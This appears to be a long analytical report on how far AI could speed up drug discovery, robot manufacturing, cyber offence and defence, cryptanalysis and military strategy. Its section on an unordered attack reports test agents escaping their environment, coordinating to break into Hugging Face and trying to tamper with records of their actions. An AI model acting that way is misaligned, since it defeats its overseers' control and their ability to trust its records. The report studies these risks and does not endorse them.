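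A drug might take 12 years to reach patients, with 5 years before trials, 6 in trials and 1 in review. If AI cut these stages to 1, 4 and 0.5 years, the drug would arrive in 5.5 years, a little over twice as fast. The number of successful drugs could rise by more. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never win approval. If better choices raised the success rate from 10 to 30 per cent, the same trials would yield three times as many drugs. Patients would eventually notice a great difference, but not in the first five years. As of August 2026, no AI-discovered drug had full approval in the United States, according to Enterprise DNA (2026).

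### Models in place of experiments

People who expect faster progress answer that AI could make many experiments unnecessary. If a model could predict how a cell responds to a molecule, a laboratory could try a million molecules in software and make only the most promising few. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, is a good precedent. It predicts in minutes to hours a shape that can take months or years to work out by experiment, and DeepMind has published predictions for more than 200 million proteins.

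Sceptics can also cite AlphaFold, which learned from roughly 170,000 protein structures that experimenters had determined over about 50 years and placed in a public archive. No comparably complete record exists for the behaviour of whole cells, which varies with cell type, surroundings and history.

The best test of the disagreement that had appeared by 2025 favours the sceptics. In *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) asked models to predict what happens in human cells when researchers raise the activity of two genes at once. The models could learn from 100 genes activated singly and 62 activated pairs, and had to predict the effects of another 62 pairs. The baseline added the separate effects of the two genes in each pair. None of the deep-learning models did better than this sum,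 which is a low standard for a tool that is supposed to replace experiments, though later models may well have improved on the result.

Materials science is in a better position, because the equations that govern atoms are known. A computer can use them to estimate whether a new crystal would be stable, and a model can train on millions of such calculations without any laboratory work. However, a stable crystal can still be very hard to make. The calculations also don't show how a battery will age over a thousand cycles, which depends on impurities, cracks and slow side reactions. Simulation could therefore greatly shorten the search for a battery material while leaving the test of its lifetime almost as long as before.

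The need for data may not be a permanent obstacle. Automated laboratories could collect in months what scattered research groups took decades to assemble, provided each measurement is quick. Later AI systems may also need far fewer examples. Both sides can therefore agree that experiments have to come first but disagree about how long that stage will last. It should be shortest where tests are fast, cheap and safe to repeat, as with proteins in a dish, and longest for processes that happen slowly inside a living person.

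Until robots improve, people will also have to collect much of that data. The Transmitter expects experiments on animal behaviour to need people for many years, and compares experimental scientists with the weavers of the Industrial Revolution. Machines took over the spinning of yarn in the 1760s, decades before weaving, and the cheap yarn brought hand-loom weavers a boom that lasted until power looms arrived. If AI makes hypotheses plentiful, people who know how to run experiments could see a similar boom, and its length would depend on how quickly robots improve.

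## Whether factories and robots can keep pace

Manufacturing depends on physical work even more than laboratory research does. An AI system might design a better battery in an afternoon, but people or machines would still have to mine the lithium, coat the electrodes and seal the cells for millions of batteries.

AI could speed up manufacturing before it has good robots. A system monitoring a battery line through cameras could show a new worker how to clear a jam, identify an oven that is delaying the other machines, and redesign the line to reduce the delay. AI could also improve the chips and machine tools that other factories buy. Better control software would let robots take over jobs on the line, probably beginning with the most repetitive. The largest change would come if automated factories could build more automated factories, because the number of available workers would no longer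 limit output.

In *The Industrial Explosion*, which they call a rough research note, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) examine a feedback loop in which robot factories build more and better robot factories. They expect this industrial explosion to start after an intelligence explosion and to move more slowly at first. A company that has trained a model can run millions of copies straight away, but a company that had perfected a humanoid robot would need years to make millions of them. AI algorithms also double in efficiency every year or less, compared with perhaps every one to four years for robot technology.

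In one respect, though, the physical feedback loop is more robust. Automated AI research keeps accelerating only if software improves faster than new ideas become harder to find. Robots that could make everything needed to build more robots would multiply at a steady percentage rate without any new ideas, as long as materials and energy lasted. Davidson and MacAskill argue in Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?* that the case for recursive self-improvement is stronger for physical industry than for software.

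### Getting more from human workers

Davidson and Hadshar expect the process to begin, as in *AI 2027*, with AI directing people. The estimated gain in physical output is

2 (better workers) × 3 (better-run firms) × 2 (more manual workers) = 12, or roughly 10.

The factor for workers comes from studies in which the best people in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average worker. The factor for firms comes from comparisons in which the top firms are about three times as productive as the mean. The last factor is based on the assumption that many office workers move to manual jobs once AI can do their old ones.

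Tenfold is probably too high. Productive firms get part of their advantage from employing productive people, so multiplying the two factors counts some of that advantage twice. Doubling the number of workers would not double output either if they had to share the same ovens and presses. If better workers and better firms together gave a factor of 3, and the extra staff added 30 per cent, output would rise about fourfold. That would still be a very large gain, equal to 70 years of growth at 2 per cent a year. But it would happen only once, because there is a limit to how efficiently people can work.

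### How fast machinery could copy itself

Further growth would require robots to replace the workers. A network of factories would make the parts for its own machines and grow as a whole, without any single robot having to copy itself. This would take it past Cotra's milestones for production. Davidson and Hadshar estimate how quickly the network could double with today's physical technology and plentiful AI to run it.

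One estimate compares what factories produce with what they are worth. In 2022, US manufacturers used about $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment and added about $2.6 trillion of value to the materials they bought. If all that value took the form of new factories and machines, the stock would double in

5.4 ÷ 2.6 ≈ 2.1 years.

Davidson and Hadshar think far better management could cut this doubling time by a factor of two to four. They also expect the gain from running factories day and night to outweigh the labour costs that the calculation ignores. This would bring the doubling time to roughly a year or less.

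Their other estimate begins with one humanoid robot. A manual worker in the United States earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked around the clock, and was twice as productive as the average person, would do six times as much work, worth $240,000. If it cost $100,000 to make, it would pay for itself in

100,000 ÷ 240,000 × 12 = 5 months.

They lengthen this to between one and two years, because the robots would have to build new factories instead of renting existing ones, and building fast is expensive. They then shorten it to about a year, because AI would replace the paid human thinking that goes into making a robot. Their main text gives a first doubling time on the order of a year, but their appendix ends with "a few years". The number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double.

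Both estimates assume that robots can already do every physical job as well as people. The one based on manufacturing also leaves out suppliers. Factories buy steel, minerals and electricity, so mines and power stations would have to double too, and those industries own much more equipment for each dollar of value they add. If a third of the value in the supply chain came from industries whose equipment was worth six times their yearly value added, the starting figure would be about 3.4 years instead of 2.1. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that some other type of equipment could hold back the growth of robots.

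### What the doubling time determines

If productive machinery doubles every year, it grows 1,024-fold (2¹⁰) in ten years. Doubling every two years instead would multiply it by only 32 over the same period.

| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in ten years | Time to grow about a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 4,096-fold | More than the Earth could hold | 10 months |
| One year | 2-fold | 1,024-fold | 10 years |
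| Five years | 1.15-fold | 4-fold | 50 years |

A five-year doubling time means growth of about 15 per cent a year, roughly the rate at which China's economy grew in its best years. With a one-month doubling time, a country could have a thousand times as much machinery in ten months, less time than a rival would need to build one ordinary factory.

The doubling time would not necessarily stay the same. In many industries, costs fall as total production rises, and Davidson and Hadshar infer from such records that robots would double in number between one and five times before their growth rate doubled. Suppose the first doubling takes a year and the growth rate doubles after every three doublings. Ten doublings then take

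3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + 0.125 ≈ 5.4 years.

If the growth rate doubles only after every five doublings, they take 7.5 years. If it doubles every time, they take just under two.

Davidson and Hadshar think that populations of very small machines could eventually double in days or weeks, noting that fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. These comparisons are weak evidence about industry, because a fruit fly eats food that other organisms have made, while an industrial system must start from ore. Their estimate of the final limit on growth is more useful. They calculate that 5 per cent of the sunlight reaching the Earth could power 10¹⁴ humanoid robots, if each used as much energy as a human body. That is more than 10,000 robots for every person alive, so sunlight would not limit growth for a long time.

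### What robots could do in November 2026

How soon any of this could begin depends on how well AI can control a robot. On 10 November, Google DeepMind announced a new robot-control model, which *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) describes as the company's most capable yet. *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report, says the company tested the model on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. A humanoid robot called Apollo 2 picked metal brackets out of bins and packed them into containers in the order the line needed them, succeeding 96 per cent of the time.

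Google did not disclose how many trials it ran, how long they lasted or whether the robot kept up with the line. A robot could pick nearly every bracket correctly and still be too slow to use. If the 96 per cent applies to each bracket, all ten brackets in a container would be right only about two thirds of the time. The job also involved no repairs, such as freeing a jammed conveyor or replacing a worn finger.

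The head of Apptronik, which makes the robot, told 宋 (2026), in *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型*, that a few weeks of extra training improved the model markedly and that it lost little performance when it moved to the real line. But a few weeks for one task is a long time in a factory with thousands of tasks, and skill at one task can be a poor guide to skill at the next. humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* reports that a robot using the previous Gemini model succeeded in 92 per cent of attempts to unscrew a light bulb but only 36 per cent of attempts to screw one in.

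General-purpose language models can now also control robots by writing and running code. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, tested them on ten household and industrial tasks using a simulated humanoid with 29 joints. Each model practised a task five times, kept its notes and code, and then attempted it in ten new scenes. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes and Claude Fable 5.2 in 43. Astra succeeded every time at fitting a part onto a cart brought by a conveyor, playing a melody on a toy piano and adding on an abacus. But in 90 attempts across all models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack, and no model finished with any laundry in the washing machine.

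The rooms, lighting and layouts varied between scenes, so the models had to cope with some unfamiliar surroundings. But they had practised every task, and they worked in a simulation, where no one has to repair worn joints or broken hands. The scores also measure progress on the task but not speed, which matters in a factory too.

Speed is still a serious weakness on real robots. *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), by Playground, a firm that evaluates robot models, found that the best language model finished one in ten of the hardest tasks on one benchmark. Each completed task took about 30 minutes and cost $115 in tokens, roughly what a manual worker on $40,000 a year earns in six hours.

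Progress has been very fast, however. Playground ranks systems by their odds of outscoring an older model on the same benchmark. The leader's odds doubled about every five months for two years, then about every five weeks from September 2026. If the faster pace lasted another year, the best system would finish nine in ten of those hardest tasks, in about three minutes and for $12 each. At the slower pace, it would finish about a quarter. Most of the recent jump came from two models released within days of each other, so the faster forecast extends a very short trend. In a test of 16 tasks on real two-armed robots, the success rate also rose, from 19.6 per cent with GPT-6 Astra to 41.2 per cent with GPT-6.2 Astra two months later, according to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026).

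Part of this progress seems to have come from general improvements in AI rather than training for robotics. GPT-6 Astra was much better than earlier models at spatial reasoning, and *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes how it used a cheap robot arm to paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. Among 21 language models that Playground compared, those that were better at coding were usually better with robots. But the newest leading models are far better with robots than expected from their coding scores, and Playground believes their makers trained them specifically for robotics. Automated AI researchers could also do that training if their company were willing to devote processors to it.

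### How many robots factories make

The International Federation of Robotics, a trade association, publishes the most widely used production figures. Its *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* reports that 5 million industrial robots were at work in 2025, 9 per cent more than a year earlier. Factories installed more than 600,000 robots that year, 59 per cent of them in China, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026). Installations exceeded the federation's forecast of 575,000, but at 9 per cent growth a year, the number of robots at work would take about eight years to double.

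Most of these robots are fixed arms that repeat a few movements. General-purpose humanoids are much rarer. Davidson and Hadshar found that manufacturers had made fewer than 100,000 in total by 2025. The million robots a month in *AI 2027* would be about 20 times the rate at which factories installed industrial robots in 2025. Robot production would have to double about every eight months to reach that rate by the end of 2028.

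### Mines, power and chip plants

Davidson and Hadshar guess that shortages of raw materials would not stop an industrial explosion. They argue that such shortages have never capped economic growth, because people have found substitutes, used less or become better at mining. This is a good argument about the long run, but economies growing by a few per cent a year had decades to adjust. The International Energy Agency found in 2021 that major new mines had taken more than 16 years on average to go from discovery to first production. Most of that time goes on exploration, studies, finance and permits. AI could do much of the paperwork quickly, but governments and towns would still have to agree to a mine.

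Energy would become a problem later. Ten doublings of today's 5 million robots would produce about 5 billion. If each used 500 watts, together they would need 2,500 gigawatts, about 70 per cent of the electricity the world now generates, not counting the power needed to make them. Solar panels have been doubling about every two years, one of the fastest rates for any physical product. Even if the whole power supply grew that fast, it would grow only 32-fold in ten years, while machinery that doubled every year would grow a thousandfold.

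Chip plants are a tighter constraint, since robots and the AI that runs them both need chips, and more chips would also speed up the software loop. An ordinary factory takes one to two years to build, and Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in less than one. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, began building its first Arizona plant in April 2021 and reached volume production in late 2024. In 2023 it blamed a delay on a shortage of workers who knew how to install the equipment, and brought in technicians from Taiwan. Its plant in Kumamoto, Japan, reached mass production 32 months after groundbreaking. That plant makes less advanced chips, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that better organisation is more likely to save months than years.

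Much of the skill in such a plant is tacit, meaning that experienced workers have never written it down. A technician may know from the sound of a pump that it is about to fail. AI cannot learn this from documents, and gathering examples by hand is slow. People usually teach a robot a new task by steering it through the task hundreds of times, according to an interview in Scientific American, *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*. Cameras and microphones on workers could collect such knowledge much faster, which is one reason AI-directed human labour might matter even if it fell far short of a tenfold gain.

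### The memory shortage of 2026

Demand from AI has outgrown the supply of memory chips that factories can produce. AI processors need large amounts of fast memory to hold a model's numbers while it runs, and three companies make nearly all of the main type. One of them, SK Hynix, said in October 2025 that it had already sold all the memory it would make in 2026. Another, Micron, announced in December 2025 that it would drop Crucial, its consumer memory brand, to free up supply for larger customers as demand from AI data centres surged.

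Memory makers could quickly switch existing supply from consumers to AI, but they could not quickly build new plants. Micron broke ground on a plant in Idaho in 2022, and at the end of 2025 it expected the first chips in 2027. Part of the delay was a business decision, because memory makers had lost billions of dollars in a 2023 glut and were wary of building too much. An AI system that forecast demand better might have persuaded them to start sooner, but construction would still have taken years.

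### What wartime factories managed

Industry can grow much faster when a government treats production as urgent than it does in peacetime. The United States made fewer than 6,000 aircraft in 1939 and about 96,000 in 1944, a sixteenfold rise, or one doubling every 15 months. Car companies built more than 3 million cars in 1941, but they stopped making them for civilians in February 1942 and switched to tanks, trucks and aircraft. Ford began building a bomber plant at Willow Run in Michigan in 1941, and by 1944 the plant was finishing a four-engined bomber about every hour. Shipyards cut the time to build a Liberty cargo ship from around 230 days to about 40.

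Industry also overcame a shortage of raw material. After Japan seized the main sources of natural rubber, American production of synthetic rubber rose from about 8,000 tonnes in 1941 to more than 700,000 in 1944. This supports Davidson and Hadshar's view that substitutes can appear quickly when people need them badly enough.

Aircraft and rubber production grew so much partly because both started small. Total US output rose by only about 90 per cent between 1939 and 1944, and roughly one in six workers was unemployed at the start of that period. Willow Run also needed about two years after opening to reach one aircraft an hour, as managers trained new workers and changed the production process.

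A similar conversion could greatly increase the supply of robots. Twelve million humanoids a year, at 70 kilograms each, would weigh about 840,000 tonnes. Car makers produce roughly 90 million vehicles a year, which at 1.5 tonnes each weigh about 135 million tonnes, so the robots would weigh less than 1 per cent as much. Car companies know how to make motors, wiring and metal frames in huge numbers, though they would have to learn to make hands and precision gears. Davidson and Hadshar likewise expect existing factories to switch to making robots before many new factories are needed.

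Converting existing factories to build robots makes the first few doublings much more plausible than recent robot sales suggest. But a car factory cannot make advanced chips, and existing chip plants are already busy. Once the convertible factories had switched, each further doubling would require new mines, power stations and chip plants. Doubling every year would mean building them several times faster than anyone does now.

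## Whether cyber attackers gain more than defenders

Of all the fields that automated AI research might speed up, cyber operations are the most like AI research itself. An agent looking for a flaw in a program reads the code, guesses where it might fail and runs it to test the guess. An agent improving training code works in much the same way. The work is almost entirely digital, a computer can check many of the results, and an attack needs no new mines, robots or chip plants. If gains in AI research carry over quickly to any other field, they should carry over to this one.

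However, both sides would get those gains. The same model can find a flaw in a hospital's software for an attacker who wants to break into the network or for the software's maker, who would want to repair it. The offence-defence balance describes which side gets more from equal effort. Chan and colleagues think the two sides could keep pace with each other, but that slow procedures inside organisations might still hold defenders back.

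### A skill that came with better coding

The main test case is Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model for cybersecurity, and that its skill came from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. The researchers asked Mythos Preview and an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, to turn flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla had already fixed into working attacks. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. The test left out some of the browser's protections, so neither figure shows how often an attack on a real user would work.

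This is a clear case of spillover, but between closely related skills. Finding a flaw depends mostly on understanding code, which AI companies train their models to do, and pretraining text includes a great deal about computer security. The result is therefore only weak evidence of spillover to subjects further from programming, such as diplomacy.

Some parts of cyber work are easier to check than others. For the kind of flaw that Carlini and colleagues mostly looked for, an automatic tool separates real flaws from imagined ones almost perfectly. There is no such check for getting through a whole network unnoticed. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview on attacks with many stages and found it better than earlier models. But it could not reliably attack well-defended networks by itself, according to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities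 and limits*. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 22 May Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated attacks from start to finish.

Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* rejects the claim that Mythos Preview finds flaws better than other models do, and criticises Anthropic for withholding details. But while testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6. That was not a controlled comparison, because the code and the effort may both have differed. Carlini and colleagues themselves say that models already on sale are very good at finding flaws and much weaker at exploiting them. If so, attackers can already find many of the same flaws, and withholding Mythos Preview mainly limits their ability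 to exploit them.

### More flaws than people can fix

Anthropic restricted the model to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software, in a programme called Project Glasswing. In the first weeks, Anthropic and these organisations found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity. Several of them told Anthropic they were finding bugs over ten times as fast as before.

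Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code is public and often maintained by volunteers. The model rated 6,202 suspected flaws as serious. Reviewers, nearly all from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of them. About 91 per cent were real, and 62 per cent were both real and serious. At that rate, nearly 3,900 of the 6,202 would be serious.

Repairs came much more slowly. Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the projects by 22 May, and the maintainers had repaired 75, about one in seven. The Cloud Security Alliance, which also counts less serious flaws, puts the figures at 1,596 reported and 97 repaired, or 6 per cent. The low numbers partly reflect the early date, because software makers conventionally get 90 days to repair a flaw before its finder publishes the details. But some maintainers had already asked Anthropic to slow down because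 they needed more time to design repairs.

Companies working on their own code did much better. In three weeks, customers of an Anthropic security product used another model to repair more than 2,100 flaws. Anthropic attributes most of the difference to these companies not having to send reports to volunteers and wait. Writing the repair therefore seems a smaller obstacle than confirming that a flaw is real, reaching the people responsible and getting them to act.

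Restricted access gives defenders a head start, though it may be short. On the day of the announcement, Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI was finishing a similar model for limited release. Anthropic added about 150 organisations in June, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), and in October it opened three tiers of access for security professionals. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate from May that openly downloadable models trail the best closed ones by about four months. If the same gap applied to cyber skills, anyone could have a comparable model about a month after the 90 days ended, leaving users only that month to install the last repairs.

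Automated AI research could make it harder for defenders to fix flaws in time. Each stronger model finds flaws that the previous one missed, so if new models arrived twice as often, defenders would have half as long to fix each batch.

### Weaknesses in the mathematics

Unlike a flaw in a single program, a flaw in an encryption algorithm can affect every program that relies on it, and the only remedy may be to replace the algorithm everywhere. Replacing it does not protect messages that an attacker has already copied and stored.

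RSA, one of the oldest and most widely used encryption systems, relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. The owner of a key publishes a number *N*, the product of two secret primes, and anyone who recovers the primes can read messages sent to the owner or forge the owner's signature. The public record for factoring an official RSA challenge number had stood at 829 bits (binary digits) since 2020. PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (September 2026) reports that this record was broken twice that month. Eric Lu of Cognition factored an 862-bit number on 3 September with the company's Devin agent, and Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit number on 19 September with Claude.

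Both records came from better engineering, as the agents adapted existing open-source software to run on idle graphics processors. The work needed by the best published factoring method grows roughly as

exp(1.923 × (ln *N*)^(1/3) × (ln ln *N*)^(2/3))

By this formula, factoring a 1024-bit number takes about 30 times as much work as factoring an 896-bit one, an amount within reach of a large data centre. Weis said many organisations with such processors could now break 1024-bit keys. A 2048-bit number, the size commonly used today, takes about a billion times as much work as a 1024-bit one. Better software engineering would not close that gap, so a threat to 2048-bit keys would have to come from new mathematics or a quantum computer.

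AI has also begun to contribute to the mathematics. In early November, Google DeepMind announced that its agents, guided by human experts, had found two weaknesses in 1024-bit RSA within weeks. According to Digg's *Google DeepMind announces AI-assisted research into two weaknesses in legacy 1024-bit RSA* (November 2026), one gets around older protections on digital signatures and the other concerns factoring such keys in bulk. Security agencies had advised against keys of this size for years, but old equipment often still depends on them.

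The announcement with the widest implications came on 5 December, when Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms and are keeping their methods secret. They say the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the new US post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics and are designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their systems to those standards by mid-2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

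On 2 December, the US National Security Agency urged operators of the most sensitive networks to switch to quantum-resistant encryption faster, though officials saw no immediate threat (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). A day later, experts quoted in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) confirmed the same day that the discovery was new, valid and related to algorithms now in use (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). Both accounts can be true, because a weakness can make an attack much easier but still impractical. Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (December 2026) relays a Financial Times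 report that the findings do not break 2048-bit RSA.

Outsiders cannot judge how serious the weaknesses are without knowing which algorithms they affect. But two companies found such weaknesses separately, within months of each other, which suggests that a third developer with a similar model could do the same and might not tell anyone.

### How the balance shifts as effort grows

Rebecca Slayton's *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* (2017) argues that cyberspace cannot be said to favour attackers in general. Many people assume it does, because an attacker needs only one way in and a defender has to guard them all. Slayton compares the value of an operation minus its cost for a particular attacker with the same quantity for a particular defender. The costs depend mainly on how skilfully each organisation manages complicated technology. On this account, attackers have often succeeded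 because defenders managed their systems badly and attackers usually had simpler goals.

Slayton's main example is Stuxnet, the malicious program that damaged machinery at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant and that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel. Stuxnet very likely cost the attackers much more than it cost the defenders. Stealing a file costs much less than making a particular machine fail in a particular way, so AI could favour attackers in one kind of operation and defenders in another.

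*How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) examines what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more, which is roughly what cheap AI labour would allow. In its model of attacks through software flaws, extra investment by both sides helps attackers at first and defenders later. To see why, suppose a program has 100 flaws, each side independently finds the same share of them, and an attacker can use any flaw it has found that the defender has not repaired. The table gives the number of usable flaws, rounded to whole numbers.

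| Share of flaws each side finds | Defender repairs all it finds | Defender repairs half | Defender repairs one in seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| 50 per cent | 25 | 38 | 46 |
| 90 per cent | 9 | 50 | 78 |
| 99 per cent | 1 | 50 | 85 |

When the defender repairs every flaw it finds, the attacker does best if both sides do a moderate amount of searching. With little searching, neither side knows of many flaws, and with a great deal, the defender has found almost every flaw the attacker has. Mozilla hopes for the second outcome. HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue* reports that Mozilla has argued AI could eventually end the era of flaws unknown to a program's makers.

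In the other columns, where the defender repairs half or less of what it finds, more searching by both sides never reduces the number of usable flaws. The repair rate for serious open-source flaws was one in seven in May, though it has probably risen since. Better models therefore help defenders only if repairs also speed up, and so far finding flaws has improved much more than repairing them.

The example leaves out one factor that helps defenders and one that helps attackers. Attackers and defenders who use similar models will tend to find the same flaws, so a defender who searches first and repairs promptly does better than the table shows. But the number of flaws can also grow, because programmers with AI agents are writing far more code than before, and any of it may contain new mistakes.

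Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to benefit more than attackers in the long run, after a difficult transition. They compare language models with fuzzers, programs that feed software random input until it crashes. Security experts once worried that fuzzers would mainly help attackers, but fuzzers are now a standard tool of defence. This is a reasonable precedent, but fuzzers only find crashes, and attackers gain more from a model that can also turn a flaw into a working attack.

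### Organisations that are slow to patch

A software patch protects only the organizations that install it. In *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), Murphy and Stone discuss "trailing-edge organizations", which run old software, have few security staff and install updates late. Many have survived because attacking them was not worth an expert's time. Murphy and Stone argue that AI removes this protection by reducing the effort each attack takes.

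Suppose an attack on a small clinic costs $5,000 in skilled labour and has a one in ten chance of bringing in $20,000. The expected return is $2,000, so a criminal seeking profit would leave the clinic alone. If AI cuts the cost to $500, the same attack makes an average profit of $1,500, even though the clinic's defences are as good as before.

Their other argument is about how quickly attackers can exploit a published repair, which reveals where the flaw was and so endangers anyone who has not yet installed the update. Carlini and colleagues report that working out such an attack used to take a skilled researcher days or weeks, and that Mythos Preview does it much faster without help. An organisation that installs updates in ten days would be safe if attackers needed two weeks, but exposed for nine days if they needed only one. Organisations would then have to install updates faster than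 today's best defenders do.

AI can also help defenders by testing updates and installing them automatically. But a hospital that installs a faulty update may lose the use of its scanners, while an attacker whose program fails can usually try again. Defenders therefore have good reason to be careful, and that care takes time even when an AI system does all the technical work.

### What attackers did in the autumn of 2026

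The best evidence on these arguments comes from real attacks. On 24 November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026), the attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to better ones. The agency judged that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not new in kind. It also judged that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the ones it had seen.

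Daily reports of breaches by unauthorised access rose at least sevenfold in Japan between the spring and October. The country's privacy regulator received 830 in the first 16 days of October, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (November 2026). That is about 52 a day, compared with fewer than 7 a day in the spring. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but the count does not establish how many. A single breach at a company that stores data for others can also lead to dozens of reports, so the number of breaches may have risen less sharply.

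On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (December 2026). "Targeting" covers everything from a failed login to a power cut, so the warning is better evidence of what attackers want than of the damage they have done.

This pattern best fits Murphy and Stone's prediction that lower costs would lead to more frequent attacks on poorly defended organisations, since the NCSC found cheap, familiar attacks that ordinary precautions would have stopped. The pattern also fits Slayton's view that poor management by defenders explains much of the attackers' success. Garfinkel and Dafoe's model is harder to test. Under their model, attacks should rise early on, when extra effort favours attackers, but they would also rise if attackers had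 simply started using AI sooner than their victims.

All these figures are counts of attacks and breaches, which makes defence look worse than it is. Nobody reports attacks that failed because a Glasswing partner had repaired the flaw in May. The share of attempts that succeed against organisations of a given kind would be a fairer measure, but no agency publishes it.

The attacks also bear on the dispute about whether AI research or wide use of AI matters more. The attackers in the NCSC's account did not need the newest models, so much of the harm came from the spread of cheap ones. That supports the emphasis on wide use, but it undermines the expectation that its effects will take decades. Criminals changed their methods within months because they don't have to satisfy regulators or reassure customers.

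### An attack that nobody ordered

AI agents carried out one of the year's most serious intrusions with no human attacker. In July, OpenAI disclosed that agents it was testing had left their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The test involved roughly 1,200 agents, according to Chan and colleagues. OpenAI had meant them to work separately on cyber exercises, but they coordinated, obtained private information from Hugging Face and tried to tamper with the records of their actions.

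The incident adds a third party to the offence-defence balance, namely AI agents that exceed their instructions. Most theories assume that attackers weigh risks against benefits, and that the threat of punishment might deter a state or a criminal. These agents may not respond to such threats. The incident also gives some reason to doubt that results from simulated networks exaggerate what AI can do, since Hugging Face is a real company with real defences. Anthropic and the AI Security Institute have also published reports on incidents in their own cyber tests.

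Defenders face the same problem. An organisation that wants to repair its systems as quickly as AI can attack them has to give its AI agents wide access and let them act without waiting for approval. That access is itself a danger if the agents might exceed their instructions. Requiring a person to approve every change reduces this risk, but it restores the delay that attackers exploit.

### Attacks on a whole country

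Crime and theft are a poor guide to what a government might do with the same tools. A strategic cyberattack would aim to cripple an opponent's armed forces, power supply or communications, perhaps at the start of a war. Chan and colleagues use cyberspace as their example of where a modest military lead could become decisive, citing a RAND report by Sulmeyer, *Artificial intelligence and the risk of strategic cyberattack* (July 2026).

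The number of flaws an attacker can find matters less for a country planning sabotage than for criminals. To switch off a power grid at a chosen hour, attackers need detailed knowledge of that grid's equipment, and they cannot rehearse on the real grid without revealing themselves. The target may also replace a machine or repair a flaw that the attack depends on the week before. These difficulties made Stuxnet expensive, and AI would ease only some of them. It could read stolen manuals, build a simulation of the grid and prepare many alternative attacks in case one failed, but the attackers could not be sure that the simulation matched the real equipment.

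A less precise attack would be easier. A state that wanted general disruption could strike thousands of poorly defended hospitals, water companies and local governments at once, and would not need any particular one to fail. Slow patching would then be a national weakness as well as a problem for each organisation. A country whose power stations and banks had patched their systems promptly would be much safer, even against an opponent with better models.

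## Whether greater intelligence wins wars and political contests

A country whose hospitals and power stations run poorly patched software may still have a strong army, loyal allies and nuclear weapons. To defeat or coerce it, a rival with better AI would need a strategy that worked despite active opposition. AI could help by speeding up weapons research, improving planning and forecasting, allowing quicker decisions in a crisis, and making persuasion more effective. Weapons research depends mostly on science and engineering, while the others depend on predicting and influencing people.

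### Finding missile submarines

Nuclear deterrence works only if a country could still retaliate after a surprise attack. The United States, Britain, France and Russia rely on submarines armed with nuclear missiles to preserve that ability, because an attacker would struggle to find and destroy them.

In a paper for OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), in *AI and International Security*, imagine that from 2030 AI makes research on undersea sensing ten times as fast. By 2040 the field would have made

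10 years × 10 = 100 years

of progress at the old pace, and reached a level otherwise expected in 2130. The US Navy plans to build twelve Columbia-class missile submarines. According to Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, construction of the first began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and the class is due to serve until late in the century. Pruet and colleagues calculate that before the twelfth boat first deploys, sensing would be fifty years beyond the level expected when it retires.

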